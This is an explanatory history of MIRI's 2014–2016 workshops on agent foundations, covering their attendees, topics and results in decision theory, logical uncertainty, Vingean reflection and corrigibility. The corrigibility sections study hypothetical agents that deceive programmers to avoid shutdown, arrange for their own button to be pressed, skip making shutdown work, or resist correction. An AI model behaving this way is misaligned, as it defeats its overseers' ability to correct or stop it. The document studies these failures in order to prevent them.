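# MIRI's invitation-only research workshops, 2014–2016

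## What were the workshops, who attended, and what were they about?

Between May 2014 and December 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran seventeen short workshops on the theory of how to make advanced artificial intelligence reliable. MIRI chose the participants, who included mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers. At most workshops, eight to thirteen people met for three days to work on problems in logic, probability and decision theory.

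MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent much of the following decade on public outreach. In early 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, and the workshops were part of that change. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, four researchers met for a week in November 2012 as an experiment, and it went well enough that MIRI held five more workshops in 2013, all under the series title "Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection". Thirty-five people took part in those five. MIRI still had only one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

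### The four subjects

At the end of 2014, MIRI set out its open problems in a research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing alone could not justify trust in a system smarter than its makers, because such a system may act in ways its makers never imagined. They wanted a formal account of good reasoning and good decisions, and compared its role to that of game trees in chess. No computer can search the whole tree of possible chess games, but nobody could have justified confidence in a chess program's shortcuts before understanding game trees. This line of work became known as "agent foundations", and four of its subjects matter for the workshops.

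Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that logic already settles but that one has not had time to compute or prove. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box with one chute going in and two coming out, containing a complex machine that drops a ball into one of the two. Ordinary probability theory can represent the uncertainty of someone who does not know which machine is in the box, but not of someone who has the full blueprint and still cannot work out where the ball will land, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, gives two requirements one might set for a good theory. If a computation cannot output both a 3 and a 7, the probabilities of those outputs should add up to at most 1, even before anyone runs it. And someone who has seen enough digits of pi should expect 8 and 3 equally often, even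 without a proof that this is so.

Decision theory studies how to choose the best available action, and the agenda's hard case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself, the copy is bound to make the same move, but neither program can physically affect the other. A method that tracks only physical causes therefore holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection. To do better, a method must work out what would follow if the program gave an output that it does not in fact give. This is a logical counterfactual, and in 2014 nobody had a satisfactory definition of one. It is also unclear what should count as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that runs the same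 algorithm in another programming language, or one that makes the same move only 98% of the time.

Vingean reflection, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about whether to trust a future or more capable agent whose exact actions one cannot predict. Engineers might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but they could not predict every decision of an artificial general running a whole war. A program that designs a smarter successor has the same problem, because if it could list the successor's moves in advance, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, most obviously that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot have general trust in its own proofs or those of an equally strong system. MIRI called this the Löbian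 obstacle. Much of the early work concerned tiling agents, which approve successors built on the same design, so that the design persists through self-modification.

Corrigibility is an AI system's cooperation with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, such as shutdown. Suppose a system has an off switch. With almost any goal, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, since it will achieve less once it is off. If it is rewarded for being off, it has a reason to get the switch pressed. The problem is to find preferences under which the system shuts down when someone presses the switch and otherwise has no interest in it. Soares and Fallenstein thought that simply penalising deception would also fail, because the system would look for manipulations that fell outside the definition.

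### The calendar

The dates, titles and topics below come mainly from *Research Workshops*, the web page where MIRI listed its events. The attendance numbers include MIRI's own staff.

| Date | Title | Participants | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–11 May 2014 | 7th Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection | 9 | Decision theory, tiling agents |
| 4–6 May 2015 | 1st Introductory Workshop on Logical Decision Theory | 9 | Decision theory |
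| 29–31 May 2015 | 1st Introductory Workshop on Logical Uncertainty | 11 | Logical uncertainty |
| 12–14 June 2015 | 2nd Introductory Workshop on Logical Decision Theory | 11 | Decision theory |
| 26–28 June 2015 | 1st Introductory Workshop on Vingean Reflection | 11 | Vingean reflection |
| 7–9 August 2015 | 2nd Introductory Workshop on Logical Uncertainty | 11 | Logical uncertainty |
| 28–30 August 2015 | 3rd Introductory Workshop on Logical Decision Theory | 11 | Decision theory |
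| 1–3 April 2016 | Self-Reference, Type Theory, and Formal Verification | 8 | Systems that model themselves |
| 28–29 May 2016 | Colloquium workshop on Transparency | 20 | Making AI systems easier to understand |
| 4–5 June 2016 | Colloquium workshop on Robustness and Error-Tolerance | 14 | Failing gracefully and detectably |
| 11–12 June 2016 | Colloquium workshop on Preference Specification | 20 | Telling a system what one really wants |
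| 17 June 2016 | Colloquium workshop on Agent Models and Multi-Agent Dilemmas | 20 | Agents whose actions affect their surroundings and each other |
| 12–14 August 2016 | 8th Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection | 9 | Decision theory, logical counterfactuals |
| 26–28 August 2016 | 1st Workshop on Machine Learning and AI Safety | 11 | Side effects, explanations, mild optimisation |
| 21–23 October 2016 | 2nd Workshop on Machine Learning and AI Safety | 8 | Concept learning |
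| 11–13 November 2016 | 9th Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection | 13 | Various agent foundations problems |
| 1–3 December 2016 | 3rd Workshop on Machine Learning and AI Safety | 10 | Concept learning, failures of proxy goals |

None of the seventeen workshops is titled "corrigibility". The agenda lists corrigibility under error tolerance, so the closest match is the colloquium workshop of early June 2016. Bourgon calls corrigibility a mid-level priority for 2015, and that summer's introductory workshops did not cover it. However, a title is weak evidence of what people discussed, especially at the workshops on logic, probability and reflection, where participants covered several problems.

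### Who came

All nine participants in the May 2014 veterans' workshop had attended earlier workshops. Three were listed under Google (Mihály Bárász, Marcello Herreshoff and Nate Soares) and two under UC Berkeley (Paul Christiano and Qiaochu Yuan).

Four MIRI people, Yudkowsky, Soares, Benya Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire, are on the attendee lists of all six introductory workshops of 2015. The lists also name forty guests, each of whom appears only once. Only five of the forty are also on a list from 2013. Twenty-eight are listed with a university or research institute, including Jan Leike of the Australian National University, Victoria Krakovna of Harvard, Ben Levinstein of Oxford and Jess Riedel of the Perimeter Institute. Eight worked at companies, including George Hotz at the AI firm Vicarious and Paul Crowley at Google. Three were independent, and one, Benjamin Fox, came from the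 Israel Defense Forces.

These lists do not show whether someone from Oxford was a professor or a student. The best guide to seniority is MIRI's count for 2013, which may not hold for later years. Fifteen of that year's thirty-five participants had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics. Three participants held faculty posts at assistant professor level or above, three were women, and almost all were under thirty. MIRI wrote that it needed to attract more experienced people.

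In 2016 the mix of participants depended on the subject. The April workshop was on type theory, a family of formal systems in which a computer can check proofs as it checks programs, and its guests included the logician Ramana Kumar of Cambridge and Jason Gross of MIT. Seven of the nine participants at the August veterans' workshop were MIRI staff, and the other two, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, were at UC Berkeley, so it must have been close to an internal meeting. Only three of the eleven participants at the first machine learning workshop, two weeks later, were from MIRI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Daniel Filan came from UC Berkeley, and Krakovna, Janos Kramar and Jelena Luketina returned after being guests the previous summer. In October MIRI staff were again the majority, five of eight participants. LaVictoire is on all thirteen participant lists that give names.

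MIRI published the participants' institutions, but not their names, for the four colloquium workshops. These workshops were part of a 22-day series of talks and workshops that MIRI ran with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports that over fifty people from twenty-five institutions took part in the whole series.

### How people got in

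Anyone could apply to a workshop, and MIRI decided whom to invite. The only full set of figures is for 2013. MIRI received 227 serious applications between June, when the application form went online, and December. By the time of its review, it had judged 60 applicants promising and still had 47 applications to process. Twenty-three of the 60 attended a workshop that year. About half of those 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI.

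When MIRI announced the May 2014 workshop, it asked readers with "a strong mathematics background" to apply for later ones even if no date suited them yet. For summer 2015, according to its review of 2014, MIRI invited promising applicants and people who had shown promise in local MIRIx groups. About twenty-five people had confirmed their interest and availability before MIRI had sent all the invitations. The 2016 colloquium series was easier to enter. In *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016), MIRI invited applications for any part of the series, which was free and included lunch and dinner.

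Through the MIRIx program, MIRI paid the expenses of workshops that other people organised. When the program launched in May 2014, MIRI (2014) offered the money to mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers. A workshop could be as informal as a few friends reading papers, eating snacks and scribbling on whiteboards, or it could be several days of research on one problem. By the time of the 2014 review, MIRIx had fourteen active groups, and about eighty-five people had attended at least one meeting. MIRI sponsored thirty-six MIRIx events in 2015. On the program's web page, MIRI said its motives included finding researchers to invite to the main workshops and to hire. MIRI had discontinued the program by 2024.

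The group in Waterloo, Ontario, shows how this could work. In *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, Eisenstat (2015) told members in February 2015 that their next meeting would continue with the same three papers, and suggested comparing the properties one might want in a prior over logical claims (the probabilities a reasoner starts from). In the *MIRIxUW workshop report*, one member describes explaining to the others what was wrong with certain published priors, and being persuaded that type theory was worth a look. Less than three months after those notes, Eisenstat attended the first introductory workshop, in Berkeley. The group may have led to Eisenstat's invitation, but this is a guess based on the dates.

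### Why the format changed

The early workshops mixed newcomers with people who had followed the problems for years. Each 2013 workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials, but in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI concluded that newcomers could seldom contribute much at a research workshop because they first needed better tutorials and more time with the problems. MIRI gave no figures, so this is the organisers' impression, but it is plausible because the subject requires so much reading before one can start.

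MIRI responded by separating research from introducing newcomers to the field. New research would come from veterans' workshops, short visits by individual researchers and the staff's own time. Newcomers would get an overview of the agenda, tutorials and MIRIx. As part of the plan, MIRI also held only one workshop in 2014, which it said was to give researchers time to write up old results and recruit.

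MIRI's introductory workshops of 2015 were three-day meetings in Berkeley, each on a single topic, where guests discussed open problems and then began projects with the staff. MIRI had earlier talked of tutorials in many cities, perhaps with one- or two-day events that did not aim for new results. By 2015 newcomers could read the agenda beforehand, and MIRI had hired a contractor, Jesse Galef, to help organise the summer workshops.

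Bensinger (2015), in *July 2015 Newsletter*, reported a three-year, $250,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, to pay for three workshops and several researcher-years of work. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked in June 2015 how MIRI measured its success, Soares, by then its executive director, listed the number of people who had attended a workshop, along with papers, collaborations and technical progress.

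### How good the record is

Nearly everything known about the workshop calendar comes from MIRI. Even Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded MIRI in 2016, sent MIRI's staff its page explaining the grant for review before publishing it. This matters little for dates and names, since MIRI had no obvious reason to invent a workshop, but the pages do contain mistakes.

The worst errors are in a second archived copy of MIRI's *Research Workshops*. It omits the veterans' workshop of August 2016, prints the April 2016 workshop twice, and puts the wrong names under two workshops outside this period, those of April 2013 and April 2017. The August workshop did take place, since MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) mentions it along with the first machine learning workshop. MIRI (2016) confirmed the second machine learning workshop in a November newsletter. The faulty copy is also the only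 source for attendance at the four colloquium workshops, so those numbers are less reliable than the rest of the table.

MIRI's summer recap mentions four weekend workshops at the colloquium, while *2016 in review* (2017) lists three, plus six workshops outside the colloquium. The totals probably differ because the fourth workshop lasted only one day, Friday 17 June.

The affiliations are less reliable. The announcement of the May 2014 workshop lists LaVictoire at the University of Wisconsin, but the workshop page lists the company Quixey. Both pages put Soares at Google and Fallenstein at Bristol, although the two had joined MIRI in April. MIRI describes everyone at the August 2016 workshop as a veteran of past ones, but Benson-Tilsen does not appear on any earlier list of names. Benson-Tilsen had visited MIRI as a researcher in 2014 and may have attended one of the colloquium workshops,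 for which no names survive.

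## What did participants work out at the workshops?

Participants wrote up some of their work as technical notes or as posts on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI launched in 2015. Most of these describe a problem or a failed attempt to solve one, and few present a finished solution.

### Uncertain preferences, May 2014

In *Loudness*, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) took up a question from the May 2014 workshop about how a powerful AI should act when its hypotheses about the right preferences disagree. They call these hypotheses moralities. The problem would arise even if someone could program the AI to do what people would want if they were smarter and had thought for longer, because the AI would still be unsure what that was.

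The obvious answer is to maximise expected utility, but the resulting decision can depend on how each morality's utility function is scaled. The method multiplies an act's utility under each morality by the probability of that morality and adds up the results. If preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard set of consistency conditions on choices between gambles, then some utility function represents them, and the same function doubled, halved or shifted by a constant represents them equally well. All these versions rank the options in the same order under a single morality, but when two moralities are combined, the choice of version can change which act comes out best.

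Suppose morality A has probability 0.6 and favours act x, while morality B has probability 0.4 and favours act y. If each morality gives utility 1 to the act it favours and 0 to the other, x has an expected utility of 0.6 and y has 0.4, so the AI does x. Halving A's utilities doesn't change the preferences they represent, but it lowers x's expected utility to 0.3, below y's 0.4, so the AI does y.

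Fallenstein and Stiennon split each utility function into a normalised version, which runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and a scale, which is the gap between worst and best in the original function. Since they assume that the AI's acts cannot change which morality is correct, any constant in a utility function adds the same amount to every act's score and drops out. What remains is a sum in which each morality's normalised utility has a weight of probability times scale. Dividing each weight by the total gives the morality's "loudness":

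loudness of m = (probability of m × scale of m) ÷ (sum of probability × scale over all moralities)

After the halving, A's weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and B's is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.7, gives A a loudness of about 0.43 and B a loudness of about 0.57.

Loudness adds up to 1 and responds to evidence as a probability does, but it is not a degree of belief. If a person's answer to some question is three times as likely under A as under B, the ratio of A's loudness to B's goes from 3:4 to 9:4, and the AI switches back to x. This possibility of learning more distinguishes the problem from combining the preferences of a whole society, where no further information could show which member was right.

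The note shows that choosing probabilities and choosing scales are a single choice as far as behaviour goes, but it does not say which scales to choose. One might object that people have intuitions about probabilities and should not hide them in a composite number. Fallenstein and Stiennon replied that people have much weaker intuitions about how strong preferences are under one morality compared with another. When an AI is learning another agent's preferences from its behaviour, there may be no fact about whether those preferences are "twice as strong" under one hypothesis as under another. Making every utility function run from 0 to 1 would settle the matter, but only by picking one particular scale.

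Yudkowsky's "Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers", a second report from the same workshop, summarises some of the work there on tiling agents, according to MIRI's *New report* (2014). Yudkowsky considered an agent that makes a series of choices and replaces itself with a successor at each step, and asked when an expected utility maximiser would choose another as its successor. One candidate condition ran into the "optimizer's curse", in which an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that it has overestimated. Maximising at every stage was therefore not the best plan. Yudkowsky avoided this problem with a function that the abstract calls "extremely artificial", and was still looking for the exact condition.

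Eleven years later, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic tiling results for expected utility maximisers. The agents use versions of updateless decision theory, which selects the best overall policy instead of the best action given the latest observation.

### Decision theory and the length of proofs, 2015

An agent that knows its own program and the program of its environment could make decisions by searching for proofs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a method in which the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof that some policy leads to each one, and adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because the proofs account for them.

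The method's weak point is its use of the logical "if", which makes "if P then Q" true whenever P is false. A deterministic agent takes only one action, so every statement about what happens if it takes another action is true, however absurd. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. It is easy to prove that the program does not output Medium, so "if it outputs Medium, it gets 3" is also provable, and the method may recommend Medium.

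The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent can fall into this trap when it reasons about itself. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its program looks for a proof that taking the $5 would bring more money than taking the $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The program finds it, and the agent takes the $5.
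2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's formal system can follow this argument, and so it proves "if S is provable, then S".
4. Löb's theorem states that a system which proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S.
5. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

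Searching from the best outcome down avoids the mistake in this case, because the program finds the easy proof that taking the $10 yields $10 before it checks any worse outcome. Soares and Fallenstein cite a proof by Benson-Tilsen that such an agent, when evaluating its own options, always selects the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. But that result depends on a trick of self-reference, and the method still gives wrong answers about the program that always outputs Low. It cannot distinguish the "if" statements that describe what would really have happened from the many others that are also true.

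At the first workshop of 2015, Scott Garrabrant of UCLA suggested comparing the lengths of the proofs. The proof that the $10 bill brings $10 is short because it follows directly from the rules. The proof that it brings nothing is longer because it depends on what the agent can prove about itself. Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if P then Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if P then not Q", then Q really would follow from P. The conjecture was deliberately informal and left "much shorter" undefined. Participants felt that it had to be wrong but couldn't find a good counterexample, and they started calling it the "Trolljecture".

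Eisenstat soon found a counterexample. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (2015), action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and nothing otherwise. Action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that this would pay 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10. But the agent takes action 2, because Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 would pay nothing.

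The proof starts by supposing that the agent takes action 1 and receives a nonzero payoff. Arithmetic must then be consistent, because otherwise the payoff would be zero. The agent's search must also have succeeded, so arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10. Arithmetic also proves that the search succeeds, and therefore that the agent takes action 1. Being consistent, it cannot also prove that action 1 pays nothing, which means the supposition is consistent with arithmetic. Arithmetic together with the supposition therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. So arithmetic refutes the supposition, which means it proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing".

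Arithmetic does not prove the opposite, so Garrabrant's conjecture gives the wrong answer. The conjecture even implies that arithmetic would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1. Limiting the length of the agent's search produces a variant in which both statements have proofs, but the wrong one has a much shorter proof.

Eisenstat traced the failure to the step from the agent's action back to the successful search that must have caused it. The step is logically valid, but people who ask what would happen if the agent took action 1 want to change the action and follow its effects while leaving its causes alone. Causal models do this by cutting the links between an event and its causes, but nobody had a good equivalent for logic.

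Holger Dell and Jonathan Lee, guests at the last workshop of that summer, helped to work out a second version, which appears in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* (2015). It starts from axioms that contradict one another: ordinary arithmetic, the claim that arithmetic is consistent, and the claim that the agent takes action 1. Contradictory axioms prove everything, but some proofs are longer than others. Each statement gets a score:

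score of Q = (length of shortest proof of not-Q) ÷ (length of shortest proof of not-Q + length of shortest proof of Q)

If Q has a proof of 10 lines and not-Q needs 990, Q scores 0.99. In Eisenstat's example, "action 1 pays 10" now has a short proof from the rules and the added axioms, while "action 1 pays nothing" needs a longer one that goes through Gödel's theorem, so the right answer scores higher. The method also fits how mathematicians handle impossible suppositions. They can reason fairly confidently about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because it takes many steps to reach a contradiction, but they can say very little about what would follow if 1 + 1 = 3.

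Eisenstat had an answer to this too. The example uses a statement X about numbers that has no short proof or disproof. Action a yields 10 if X is true and nothing if X is false, while action b yields 5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short proof that a yields 10, so it takes b. If it took a, it would have to have found such a proof, and a would yield 10, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements. This brief argument works just as well when X is false and a would have yielded nothing.

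Strictly speaking, the example targets a stronger version of the revision, which assumes that arithmetic proves only truths, not just that it is consistent. But the post was updated to say that the revised conjecture fails, and Malo Bourgon counts both versions as refuted. One commenter wavered, then kept the conjecture as the best candidate available, arguing that saying what a similar but different program would do seems to require some reasoning from an action back to mathematical facts.

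Bourgon writes that MIRI "ultimately rejected" the proof-length approaches, though its researchers still gave them some thought. *Counterfactual Induction*, a later post, uses the idea in a variant of logical induction, the 2016 method for assigning probabilities to logical claims. The variant gives definite answers about impossible worlds but requires a looser notion of probability.

The June workshop on decision theory led to work on a separate question: what will several programs do if each decides by trying to prove things about the others? *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case* (2015) describes a method for answering this for a finite number of programs. The first step is to assume that arithmetic is inconsistent, so that every claim counts as provable, and work out what each program would do. At each later stage, a claim counts as provable only if it held at all the earlier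 stages. Eventually the results stop changing, and they then show what the programs actually do.

The post's infinite example is an infinite series of programs called Procrastination Bots, which play the prisoner's dilemma. Each bot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with the next bot in the series. Löb's theorem implies that any two of these bots cooperate, even though each one only defers to the next. Such endless deferral would be a serious fault in an agent that had a task to finish.

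### Vingean reflection, June 2015

Löb's theorem also leads to the Löbian obstacle. Suppose that an agent acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and is deciding whether to build a successor that uses the same rule and formal system. All it knows about the successor's future actions is that the successor will have proved them safe. To approve the successor, it therefore needs to prove, for every action, "if the system proves that this action is safe, then the action is safe". By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves that the action is safe. The agent could then prove that every action was safe, including disastrous ones. The agent could still trust a successor with a weaker system, but each further successor would need a still weaker one.

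A design that allows more trust can fail in the opposite way, through the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it does not matter when. If the agent is sure that its successor will press the button, it can leave the job to the successor. Each successor can do the same, and then no agent ever presses the button.

By June 2015 MIRI had designs that avoided both problems. *Vingean Reflection* (Demski, 2015) reviews them in its report on that month's workshop. An early design, Marcello's waterfall, permits an endless chain of successors, each slightly different from the last, but it procrastinates. A modified version, the consistency waterfall, doesn't procrastinate, and neither does another design, model polymorphism. Researchers were still dissatisfied, but had trouble saying exactly what was wrong. Demski therefore sets out harder tests, crediting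 them to the workshop discussions and to earlier work.

In the imitation problem, an agent faces a decision that would take a great deal of computing. It sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, choose some action, and it can prove that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe. The agent still can't justify saving the effort by doing the same, because it would have to infer that the action is safe from the fact that its own system proves it safe, and Löb's theorem rules out that inference. The waterfall agents trust their successors but not exact copies. Model polymorphism lets an agent trust a copy's future decisions, but not its decision about the present case.

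A commenter objected that an agent should not pass this test. If a perfect predictor told the agent that it was about to take a certain action, the agent would conclude that the action must be safe and take it, whatever it was. The commenter wanted a guarantee that some version of the agent had done the checking rather than relying on another version. In reply, Demski added the condition that the agent must know that the copy decided for itself, or at least that the chain of copies imitating copies ends. This answers the objection but narrows the test, since the agent now needs to know how its copy reached the decision as well as what it decided.

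The notebook problem is about trusting one's past self. An agent runs out of memory, so when it proves a difficult theorem it writes the result in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver had proposed that the agent should act on "this is provable", or "it is provable that this is provable", just as it would act on the statement itself, without formally believing the statement. This more or less solves the notebook problem, but it does not help with imitation, because the agent can tell that its copy had some such chain of "provables" without knowing how long the chain was.

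Demski's third test concerns self-destruction. An agent with a strict safety requirement may have reason to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe in future. The waterfall agents avoid this by replacing themselves with slightly altered versions, so they rewrite themselves every time they examine their own code. Model polymorphism passes the test, but Yudkowsky argued that it did so only on a technicality, because the agent trusts its future self merely for being in the future. Demski could not find a stricter test that reflected this objection.

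All these designs rely on proofs, but a practical agent would have to reason with probabilities. Christiano had a probabilistic system that could reason about itself, but Demski reports that it has its own version of the procrastination paradox. LaVictoire and Fallenstein were looking for a fix when the workshop ended.

Fallenstein and Kumar's "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", published that August, extended one of the proof-based designs. HOL is a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer. Bourgon says the paper shows that one can specify an infinite chain of reasoning systems, each of which trusts the next, provided that none of them can put off a task for ever. He calls this a partial solution to both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, and adds that MIRI's staff disagreed about what more a real system would need. The paper came out seven months before the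 April 2016 workshop on self-reference, which Fallenstein and Kumar both attended, so it cannot be a product of that workshop. MIRI says the two had also attended a workshop in Oxford in November 2013, but Bourgon does not connect the paper with any workshop.

Recent work has moved towards agents that use probabilities. Demski and colleagues start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* summarises their theorem that an agent using a version of updateless decision theory has no strict preference for modifying itself, given a coherent prior and logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what it knows. Omniscience is a large assumption here, because such an agent could work out its successor's decisions in advance. The note is also an attempt to replace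 omniscience with a weaker condition, and Demski discusses plans for another tiling theorem in *Coherent Care*.

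## Did "Corrigibility" and "Logical Induction" come out of the workshops?

Both papers deal with problems on MIRI's agenda, and several of their authors attended workshops. But there is no good evidence that either paper's main idea came from one. Apart from its authors' attendance, nothing connects "Corrigibility" to a workshop. Scott Garrabrant attended a workshop in May 2015, but he had the main idea behind "Logical Induction" nine months later, on a walk to work.

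### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent that maximises expected utility and has a shutdown button. They did not expect anyone to fit such buttons to real agents, but shutdown is the crudest form of correction and therefore a good place to start. The programmers have one utility function for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that:

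1. the agent shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. it has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button;
3. it has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it;
4. it builds other agents only if they obey the button too;
5. it otherwise pursues its normal goal.

In the paper's model, the agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. The simplest combination uses the normal utility function if nobody presses the button and the shutdown function if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 3, and there is an even chance the programmers will press the button. The agent expects 6.5. If deceiving the programmers would cut the chance of a press to 10% but reduce the value of normal operation to 9, the agent would expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4, so it would deceive them. If shutdown were worth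 20, it would try to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Utility indifference, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, aims to remove both incentives by adding a correction, f, to the value of shutdown:

utility if nobody presses the button = normal utility

utility if someone presses it = shutdown utility + f

f = (expected normal utility if nobody presses it) − (expected shutdown utility if someone does)

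Here f is 10 − 3 = 7, so both outcomes are worth 10. The correction depends on the agent's first action. If the agent deceives the programmers, normal operation is worth 9, f falls to 6, and the total is 9 with or without a press. Honesty is worth 10, so the agent has no reason to deceive them. It will still shut down when told to, because nothing it does after the press can change f.

Soares and colleagues nevertheless judged the technique inadequate, for two main reasons. The first is that it gives the agent no incentive to make sure shutdown works. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery. Making the machines obey the shutdown button takes a little extra work, which lowers the value of normal operation from 10 to 9.9. If the agent skips this work, a shutdown will leave the machines running, which the shutdown function rates at −100. But f then rises to 110, which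 brings the value of shutdown back to 10. The agent gets 10 if the machines ignore the button and 9.9 if they obey it, so it skips the work. It does so however little work it saves and however bad the consequences of a failed shutdown.

The other failure is that the agent may arrange for its shutdown button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose it will get a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility, given no press, would be 10, and the correction would make shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing damage after any bad luck so that the programmers would press it.

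Soares and colleagues thought a better treatment of counterfactuals might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery problem, because compensating the agent for a shutdown is the whole point of the technique. Armstrong's own version avoids the machinery problem, but the agent then acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles. Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else would not help, since it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

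Shutting down is also hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping its cranes at once, but if it had to dismantle everything first, parts of the agent would stay active for days.

Making the agent uncertain about its goal is not enough either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and does not yet know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would want to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

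### Where "Corrigibility" came from

MIRI released "Corrigibility" in October 2014, five months after its only workshop of that year. MIRI's *New paper* announcement credits the work to its research team, which then consisted of Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares, and to Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. The "AI & Ethics workshop" mentioned in the announcement was separate from MIRI's series. It was part of an academic conference in Austin, Texas, where Soares presented the paper in January 2015.

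Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares all attended the May 2014 workshop, but Armstrong did not. According to MIRI's published attendance lists, Armstrong had attended workshops in April and November 2013 with Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, but without Soares. So no workshop before "Corrigibility" included all four of its authors.

The announced topics of the May 2014 workshop were decision theory and tiling agents. Participants may also have discussed shutdown, since MIRI later described them as working on "a variety of problems related to Friendly AI", its name at the time for what became AI alignment, and it introduced corrigibility as a new problem area in Friendly AI. But MIRI credited that workshop with two other reports, "Loudness" and Yudkowsky's on tiling. "Corrigibility" has no acknowledgements section, and its only note on support names MIRI itself.

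Utility indifference, the technique at the centre of the paper, is also older than the workshops. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) traces it to a 2010 paper by Armstrong, two years before MIRI's first workshop. The other three authors were colleagues at MIRI by the summer of 2014 and did not need a workshop to talk. They most likely took up Armstrong's idea as part of their ordinary work, though a conversation in May may have helped.

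### Corrigibility after the paper

MIRI expected modest progress on error tolerance in 2015 but, by Malo Bourgon's account, made only limited progress. Its researchers tried to build better models of corrigible agents but had no big breakthrough. Bourgon suggested that the problem might be harder than MIRI had thought, or that solving it might require better theories of logical uncertainty. He was more hopeful by mid-2016, partly because of discussions at that year's colloquium series. So the workshops may have contributed more to later work on corrigibility than to the original paper.

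The machinery problem remains. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can keep an agent responsive to shutdown instructions, but only in a weak sense and under several assumptions. One is that the agent remains able to shut down, along with any agents it has built, whatever it did earlier. The machinery example shows how that assumption could fail. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since the 2015 paper in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. Researchers still use the paper's five requirements, and Nayebi (2026) restates them as the definition of corrigibility.

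In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the problem supports the fears people base on it. The usual argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of them. Showing that the agent would resist shutdown even as it caused a catastrophe requires further assumptions about what it values and how much, beyond the claim that survival is useful.

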